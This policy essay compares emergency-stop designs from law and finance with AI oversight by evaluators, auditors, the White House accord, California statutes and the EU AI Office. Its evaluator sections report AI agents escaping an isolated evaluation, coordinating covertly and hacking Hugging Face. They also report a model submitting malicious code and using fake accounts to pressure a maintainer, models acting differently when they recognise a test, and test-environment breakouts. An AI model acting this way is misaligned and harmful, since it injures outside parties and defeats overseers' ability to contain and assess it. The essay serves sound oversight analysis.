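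In the Roman Republic, "dictator" was the title of a lawful temporary office. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who normally ran the government, to appoint a dictator, though neither could appoint himself. The dictator had vast military and police powers but relied on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. His term lasted at most six months and was not renewable. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about 90 dictators over 300 years, none of whom overstayed. The rule worked only while powerful men obeyed it. Sulla and Julius Caesar, each backed by an army, later revived the title without the time limit.

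John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), treat the separation between declaring an emergency and acting on it as a central feature of the Roman model. A consul lost authority when he appointed a dictator, so he had good reason to make sure the crisis was real. An official who gains power by declaring an emergency has the opposite incentive. Ferejohn and Pasquino also observe that established democracies since the Second World War have mostly avoided special constitutional powers of this kind, preferring ordinary laws that delegate extra authority to the executive. These laws often let the executive declare the emergency too.

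France's constitution lets the president both declare an emergency and exercise the emergency powers. Charles de Gaulle used these powers in April 1961, when generals in Algeria mutinied. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept them for five months. Since 2008, the Constitutional Council has had to publish an opinion after 60 days on whether the conditions for the emergency still exist, and leading members of parliament can ask for one after 30.

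A minister who could both declare an AI emergency and order a shutdown would be in the same position as de Gaulle, who declared an emergency and then used the powers it gave him. An inspector who gains no new authority by declaring a model dangerous is closer to the Roman consul, who named a dictator but did not receive the dictator's powers himself.

### A larger majority for each extension

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote *The Emergency Constitution* after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected more terrorism and feared that each attack would lead to permanent new restrictions on liberty. He proposed letting the government take extraordinary measures immediately, including detaining suspects without the usual evidence, while making the emergency steadily harder to prolong.

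| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None beyond the executive |
| Next two to three months | Simple majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every further two months | 80% |

The government would need 80% support after about seven and a half months at the latest. Once an emergency ended, the majority required for a new one would come back down on the same timetable, so the government could not avoid the 80% requirement by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next day.

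Ackerman expects the rising vote requirement to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the measures can support them while the public is frightened and vote against them later without looking weak. The governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the country's sole protector if the emergency depends on its opponents' consent.

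But a government that needs those votes also has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore leave the power to intervene with the executive but have its political rivals inspect how it uses that power. Opposition parties would get most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before every vote, in secret session if necessary.

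Critics doubted that votes could protect the people most at risk. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected to detaining people without individual suspicion, however large the majority in favour. Emergency measures often fall on unpopular minorities, whom an 80% majority can ignore as easily as a 51% one. Tribe and Gudridge questioned whether a country can keep an emergency regime separate from its ordinary constitution. Both objections carry less weight for AI, where an order's immediate target is a company with lawyers and lobbyists.

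A weakness that matters more for AI is that, at the last stage, 21 legislators out of 100 could end a state of emergency while the danger remains. Ackerman accepts this because he expects public panic to subside unless attacks continue. But a model that can break into hospital networks will still be able to do so in eight months, although the hospitals may have improved their defences by then.

### The National Emergencies Act

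In 1973 a US Senate committee found about 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extra authority in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Four declared emergencies were still in force, including one that President Truman declared in 1950 about "communist imperialism" and one about a postal strike in 1970.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring these powers under control. The president can still declare an emergency alone, but must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. Congress was supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months.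 It could end one by a simple majority in both houses, through a "concurrent resolution" that did not need the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that last check in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had overruled the government's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies law to match in 1985, and ending an emergency has since required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, arguing that joint and concurrent resolutions both fully expressed the power of Congress. He was wrong about the practical effect, because a concurrent resolution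 would have ended an emergency over the president's objection.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force for as long as the president wants it, whereas under Ackerman's rule 21 could end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one had become law, and it ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after the declaration.

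Congress neglected the six-month reviews as well. The Senate's foreign relations committee carried out two, in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another meeting about ending an emergency until 2005 or later. The law set no penalty for skipping a review, and an emergency continued even if nobody met.

The one-year limit has been almost as weak, because the official who wants the power can renew it with a short notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest, which froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis of November 1979, was still in force 46 years later, when President Trump renewed it again. An emergency about property in Iraq dates from 2003. President Obama ended its main measures in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and it was up for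 renewal again in May 2026. Emergencies have occasionally expired by accident. One about Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, which a government may reasonably want to keep for decades. Their length is better evidence that Congress never wrote a permanent sanctions procedure than that presidents invented threats. For a long time, presidents used the other emergency powers more sparingly. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on the sanctions law, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina.

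That restraint was a habit that the law did not enforce. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calculates that in the first year of his second term President Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency. The count is rough because it covers orders that contain the word "emergency". Diamond's main example is the energy emergency of January 2025. The administration used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while blocking wind projects, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of energy.

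### Stretching an old power

The sanctions law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block property and regulate imports, among other things. Trump was the first president to use it to impose tariffs, in 2025. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs.

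The president had claimed a power to set tariffs "of unlimited amount, duration, and scope", as the Court put it (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). The Court replied that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them, and that the Constitution gives taxation to Congress, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

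The ruling limited what the president could do in an emergency, but it did not end the emergencies. A month later, Trump renewed the one he had declared over the trade deficit. According to Diamond, courts often regard the declaration itself as a political question that they should not decide. Nearly 100 legal provisions require nothing more than a declaration, which leaves judges little to review.

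Court review was also slow. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the appeals, and some had been in place for about a year when the Supreme Court decided the case. An AI developer that lost its main product for a year might go out of business before a court ruled in its favor.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that emergency orders meet more resistance in court when they affect well-funded American companies than when they affect foreigners with few ties to the United States. Large AI developers could afford to sue. A hospital or small business that relies on a withdrawn model might not be able to, and the court might not hear about its losses.

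To reduce the risk that officials will stretch a power beyond its purpose, a legislature can list the permitted measures, such as limits on users, withdrawal or full shutdown, and state what officials must find before using each one. Without such a law, officials will use whatever powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to take two Anthropic models offline.

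### Mine inspectors and workplace inspectors

Two safety agencies in the US Department of Labor show what happens when the law does or does not let inspectors stop work on the spot. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most other private workplaces.

A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except the people needed to correct the danger. The law defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it. The order must describe the danger and the area in detail, and it lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is gone. The mine operator can appeal to an independent commission within 30 days, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. The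 operator must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift, and for up to four hours of the next one, even if the order turns out to be wrong.

An OSHA inspector who sees workers in a trench that may collapse can only urge the employer to get them out. If the employer refuses, the inspector warns the workers, posts a notice and recommends that the Labor Department ask a federal court for an order. A judge can issue one without hearing the employer, but it expires after five days. Employers had feared that inspectors would abuse the power to shut down work, and in 1970 Congress chose to require a court order. Congress also let workers at risk sue to make the Secretary of Labor seek an order if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to do so.

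The mine inspector's order takes effect at once, which matters when methane is building up in a tunnel. But so does a mistaken order, and the company can't get quick relief. OSHA's procedure protects employers better against mistakes, but workers may die before a judge reviews the case. The difference also reflects how well each inspector knows the site. MSHA must inspect every underground mine in full four times a year, while OSHA and its state partners cover millions of workplaces, most of which they rarely or never visit.

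No study isolates the effect of the power to stop work. Deaths in American coal mines have fallen greatly since inspectors first received that power in 1952, but the number of miners also fell, machines replaced much of the most dangerous work, and Congress tightened other rules. OSHA rarely asks a court for an emergency order, perhaps because employers usually comply when asked, or because the procedure discourages officials from trying.

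The best experiment on inspections comes from California. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that workplaces chosen at random for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar uninspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Unlike federal OSHA inspectors, California's inspectors can themselves prohibit the use of a dangerous machine or area. But the study measured the effect of inspection as a whole, including fines and advice, so it can't show how much the power to prohibit use contributed.

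The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia shows the danger of relying on stop orders alone. In 2009, MSHA inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times under a separate power that covers repeated serious violations. Each order ended when the company fixed the particular problem. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners. The mine's superintendent later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included warning workers underground when inspectors arrived, so they could cover up violations. The power to stop work gave the company a stronger motive to hide hazards, and the narrow orders did not make the whole mine safe.

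AI regulators could face the same pattern. A developer might fix each fault an evaluator found without changing the practices that caused it.

### Stock market circuit breakers

A mine inspector's order depends on one person's judgement. American stock exchanges stop trading without anyone's judgement, using three thresholds for the fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes.
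- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. The pause in trading gives investors time to check the news, find cash and decide whether the new price is sensible.

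It may also make them sell sooner. Someone who fears being locked in when trading stops has a reason to sell as the price nears the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), show in theory that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely.

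On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January it hit the first again, reached the second a minute or two after trading resumed, and closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the system that night. The small gap between the thresholds probably made the rush to sell worse, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

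The American experience has been better. The index hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It never reached the second threshold, and finished those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. But its members had designed and run the system, and nobody can observe what the market would have done without it. Even a very short pause may help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second halt in one futures contract.

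Stock-market circuit breakers can work without human judgement because everyone can see the index, it changes by the second and a mistaken halt stops trading for only 15 minutes. No measure of AI danger meets all these conditions. An automatic stop is more realistic for a narrow problem inside a developer's systems, such as an agent that contacts a forbidden network. Software could cut that agent's connection for a few minutes while a person looks at the logs. An automatic ban on a whole model would be much more disruptive and would give the developer a strong motive to keep its test results just below the threshold.

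### Designing an emergency stop

A short first order limits the harm from a mistake. The earlier illustrative calculation set the harm of stopping a safe model at 1 and the harm of leaving a dangerous one running at 19. Suppose the harm of stopping a safe model builds up evenly over a year, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Stopping it for the whole year has an expected harm of 0.9. Stopping it for one week, while reviewers find out whether it is dangerous, has an expected harm of less than 0.02, and a ten-week review raises that to about 0.17. These numbers assume that the reviewers reach the right answer, which they may not be able to do in a week. But an immediate stop is much easier to justify if the law also sets a tight deadline for the review.

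Whoever issues the order should have to give written reasons. The mine inspector has to describe the danger, whereas the National Emergencies Act only requires the president to name the laws he will use. An order to an AI developer could state the finding, the measure and what the developer must do to have it lifted. Publishing the full reasons might teach criminals how to misuse the model, so the authority could give the full version to the reviewers and publish a shorter one.

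If an emergency order lapses on a fixed date, the authority has to show that the danger justifies an extension, whereas if it lasts until someone lifts it, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. The American emergencies show that a fixed date achieves little when the official who issued the order can extend it by notice. The first extension should need the agreement of a second body, and later ones should need stronger evidence or wider approval, an approach similar to Ackerman's rising majorities.

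An emergency order with a time limit can expire while the model is still harmful. The mine order avoids this by lasting until the hazard is gone. Under an AI law, the emergency period could be used to prepare an ordinary decision, with full evidence and a right of appeal, that would replace the emergency order before it lapsed. The developer could also stall until the order expired, so the law could pause the time limit for as long as the developer withheld access or records that the reviewers needed.

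## AI evaluators who can look but cannot stop

The quality of an emergency order against an AI model depends on the evidence behind it. The specialists who gather that evidence mostly work for bodies with no power to intervene, and they rely on developers for access. When they find something alarming, the developer has so far usually decided what to do about it.

### What evaluators may see, and on what terms

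AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to see a model, so Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI first. The government has said since founding the institute in 2023 that AISI is not a regulator. But as part of a ministry, AISI can take a finding straight to ministers and the security agencies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, also works by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI can test models with published weights without permission, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation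 of China's DeepSeek models. Its standing within the government is less secure. A June 2026 executive order on voluntary federal reviews of models before release gave CAISI no role, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Commerce Department would not answer questions about this.

The contracts that give METR, a private non-profit, its access can also restrict what it publishes. METR disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication.

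An evaluator who finds an alarming result normally starts by warning the company, which can add a filter the same day if its managers listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from the company's own staff months before its models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator may find it even harder to get managers to listen.

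Telling officials helps if one of them has the power to act. Publishing can bring pressure from customers, investors and courts, but a confidentiality agreement may limit what an evaluator can reveal, and some details would help attackers. An evaluator can also stop cooperating in protest, but it would then lose access to the next model, and the developer would lose only an endorsement. A financial auditor's resignation has more effect. When an auditor quits an American listed company, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement with the auditor about the accounts. AI developers have no such duty when an evaluator stops working with them.

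### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR's investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 is the fullest example of an outsider studying a serious AI incident from inside the company. A month earlier, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which many AI agents worked separately on test problems. The agents found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face.

METR's three investigators studied what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which the investigators thought was a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers.

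The finding about motive is less certain than the counts, because the investigators had six days on site and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts. OpenAI had also published its own account of how the agents coordinated, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) listed among the news of early August. METR added a check by people who had not designed the failed evaluation and had no product to defend.

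METR could not require OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and decided for itself how to respond. Public authorities reacted to the incident separately. On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, which MLex (2026) linked to policymakers' growing reluctance to let companies grade their own safety. Later that month, the White House and six companies agreed that developers should make sure their models do not hack into other systems.

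On 16 November, four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could sue without METR's permission or a formal referral, and METR had no right to demand a lawsuit. But both sides can use METR's published report, which is probably the most an evaluator can hope for without a legal route to an enforcer.

### The network that AISI expected to be hard

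AISI's 1 December result concerned what a model could do, whereas METR had investigated something that had already gone wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra, like GPT-6 Astra, took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed. The newer model typically needed about five hours and $168, about an eighth of the older model's time and less than half its cost. Both models did original security research along the way. No model had beaten AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

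Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up error, which AISI disclosed, gave the models more initial access than intended. The error is a reason for caution about what an attacker could do starting from nothing. But if all the models started with the same access, it does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed where the newer models succeeded.

By the time AISI published, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks. Any consequence of the models' "Critical" cyber rating comes from OpenAI's safety policy, which OpenAI interprets and can rewrite. The NCSC warned potential victims, but any other response was up to OpenAI.

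AISI may have told ministers or OpenAI more in private than it published, and a private warning may have led OpenAI to tighten a safeguard. Outsiders can't tell, which is a weakness of relying on informal influence. A rule requiring developers to answer serious findings in writing, as the US Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB, would at least leave a record of who decided what.

### When the test itself does harm

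In July 2026, an AISI test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 interfered with a real software project, though inspection is supposed to leave the outside world unchanged. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the outcome could have been worse if the project had accepted the code.

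AISI replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked, and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In one version, AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

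Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

Developers have caused similar incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests that exceeded their intended limits. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

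A simulated network is a sensible default for outside evaluators as well, since it can answer most questions about hacking ability. An evaluator who wants a live connection could be required to show why a simulation would not be enough. Someone should watch the test as it runs and be able to cut the connection immediately. An inspector therefore needs a limited power to intervene in its own experiments.

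A sealed test environment is less realistic, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave unusually well. The seal can also fail, as it did with OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, so somebody has to test the barriers before testing the model.

An evaluator that causes an incident shouldn't be the only judge of it. AISI investigated its own test, and Anthropic assessed its own model. To their credit, both published findings that embarrassed them, but both had a reputation at stake. Requiring evaluators to report such incidents promptly to an outside body and to warn anyone affected would hold them to the standard most people want for developers.

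### The White House accord

American policy in late 2026 relies on companies hiring their own inspectors. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking.
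2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu reports. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

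The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

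The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. It is also unclear how much the auditor will examine. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, but the December statement describes someone hired to "monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company follows all its procedures and still not know whether the model can break into a hospital's computer systems, because finding that out requires tests like AISI's.

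Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor too. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord leaves the committee to ensure that problems are fixed. If the auditor objects to a release and the directors disagree, the accord provides no appeal to a public authority.

A board committee has some power to intervene, because directors can dismiss a chief executive or order managers to delay a model. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who resist him. Directors also owe duties to shareholders, who lose money when a model stays off the market, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

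The chair of the White House AI task force, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have a body of this kind, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and answers to a government regulator. An AI version without such powers would add another set of standards with no one to enforce them.

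### California's two auditing laws

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition and work out how to suspend or end it. An organisation may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the organisation must be free of the company's control.

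GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states expressly that developers do not have to engage an evaluation organisation to build or release a model. These organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to report what they found in any particular model. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

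The first version of SB 813 was much stronger and would have let private bodies certify models and withdraw the certificates, as the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. In court, a developer with a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Losing the certificate would not have shut a model down, but it would have immediately raised the developer's legal risk, which would have given private inspectors a mild power to intervene. It would also have given developers a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Lawmakers dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

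AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. Covered audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking ability would probably fall outside the definition. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a report on any deficiencies, possible remedies and gaps in the evidence, but nothing in the law requires the auditor to send it to the state.

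An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report their own firm for violating it, but it creates no equivalent channel for an auditor that thinks the developer's model is dangerous. The auditor's contract with the developer will largely determine whom the auditor may tell.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Supporters can fairly tell critics that a state has to decide who counts as a competent auditor before it can require an audit. But the register does not arrive until 2029, and OpenAI released two flagship models in the last four months of 2026.

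Other American proposals would connect the auditor to someone who can act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis of an earlier draft, describes two. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, covers large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

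| Scheme | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Who sees the full report? | Who could act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, with no legal duty | The board committee | The company |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The audited company | The company |
| Illinois SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Yes, every year | The company; the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency may have access | The company, and state authorities where the law allows |
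| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | CAISI receives the results | The Attorney General or another agency, on CAISI's referral |

Only the federal draft sets out a full referral system, in which a public body reads the results and passes cases to an enforcer. It would also let CAISI suspend or revoke auditors' licences.

### Auditors paid by the companies they check

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that an auditor that depends on a company for its fee will go easy on that company. The danger is greater when the auditor has few clients. If its only income is $1 million a year from each of three frontier developers, offending one puts a third of that income at risk. A ban on tying the fee to the audit's results, like California's, does not help much, because the company can pay the agreed fee and hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

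The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

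The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a frontier model, on which two competent teams may honestly disagree. Still, the effect was so large that it is hard to believe professional pride alone will keep AI auditors strict.

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposes some similar safeguards for AI. It suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not rely on any one developer. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models. They would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions, and confidentiality rules would cover only matters such as trade secrets and national security. Unlike the Gujarat scheme, the proposal would still let the developer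 engage its own evaluator.

Refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can still refuse to show it the next model, so a legal right of access, like the one in the Illinois bill, matters as much as who funds the evaluator.

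Past and future jobs can also influence auditors. AB 1405 bars people from auditing a company's work if they had a material role in that work during the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends. A longer ban would have made it harder to recruit from a very small pool of experts, but the people a developer would most like to hire are often those best able to find its mistakes.

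Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier version of AB 1405 on different grounds. They argued that recognised professional standards, credentials and liability for misconduct matter more than an auditor's third-party status, and that the existing supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". Their concern about supply is valid, because assigning auditors at random achieves little if only three firms can do the work and two of them advise the same developer.

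American securities law offers a safeguard that would work even with few evaluators. Since 1995, if an auditor finds a likely illegal act with a material effect on a listed company's accounts, and senior managers fail to deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the Commission within another business day. The auditor still can't stop the company from doing anything, but neither the managers nor the board can lawfully keep the finding to themselves, and an auditor who stays silent also breaks the law. An AI version would need a definition of a serious finding and a public authority to receive reports.

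## The European AI Office: both powers in one body

Evaluators in Britain and the United States mostly depend on others to act on what they find. The European Union has given both powers to its AI Office, which can demand access to a frontier model, test it and require the developer to take it off the European market. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the EU AI Act of 2024 treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

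These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

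### From an alert to a withdrawal

| Step | What the Act requires first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category | A majority of the scientific panel |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for the information in order to assess compliance | The Commission |
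| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states |
| Compliance with basic duties, such as documentation (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission |
| Mitigation of a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission |
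| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to comply with one of the requests above | The Commission, after hearing the developer |

The Commission can request information without waiting for an alert. National authorities can ask it to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act.

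The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can issue an alert only if at least 31 of them vote for it. It cannot question a developer directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the member leading a task to have the support of a third of the panel to seek information from a developer. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or sees a risk to confidentiality. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

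The EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, extends this access to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state during a test. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. On paper, this is much deeper access than AISI or METR usually gets.

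Before it demands access or requires the developer to act, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Agreeing on commitments can be much quicker than imposing an order the developer contests, and the developer may know best which safeguard would work. But an authority that wants to avoid a dispute can accept commitments that are too weak. The Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

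The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require mitigation of a systemic risk, but the European Commission's *Article 93* sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. Read literally, these rules let the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to require a mitigation such as a filter. EU law's general principle of proportionality should prevent that result, because the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

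### A request backed by a fine

The measures that the Commission can "request" under Article 93 are binding. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes developers' duties as "enforceable" through such requests, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. Article 93 does not give the Commission the power to disconnect a model itself.

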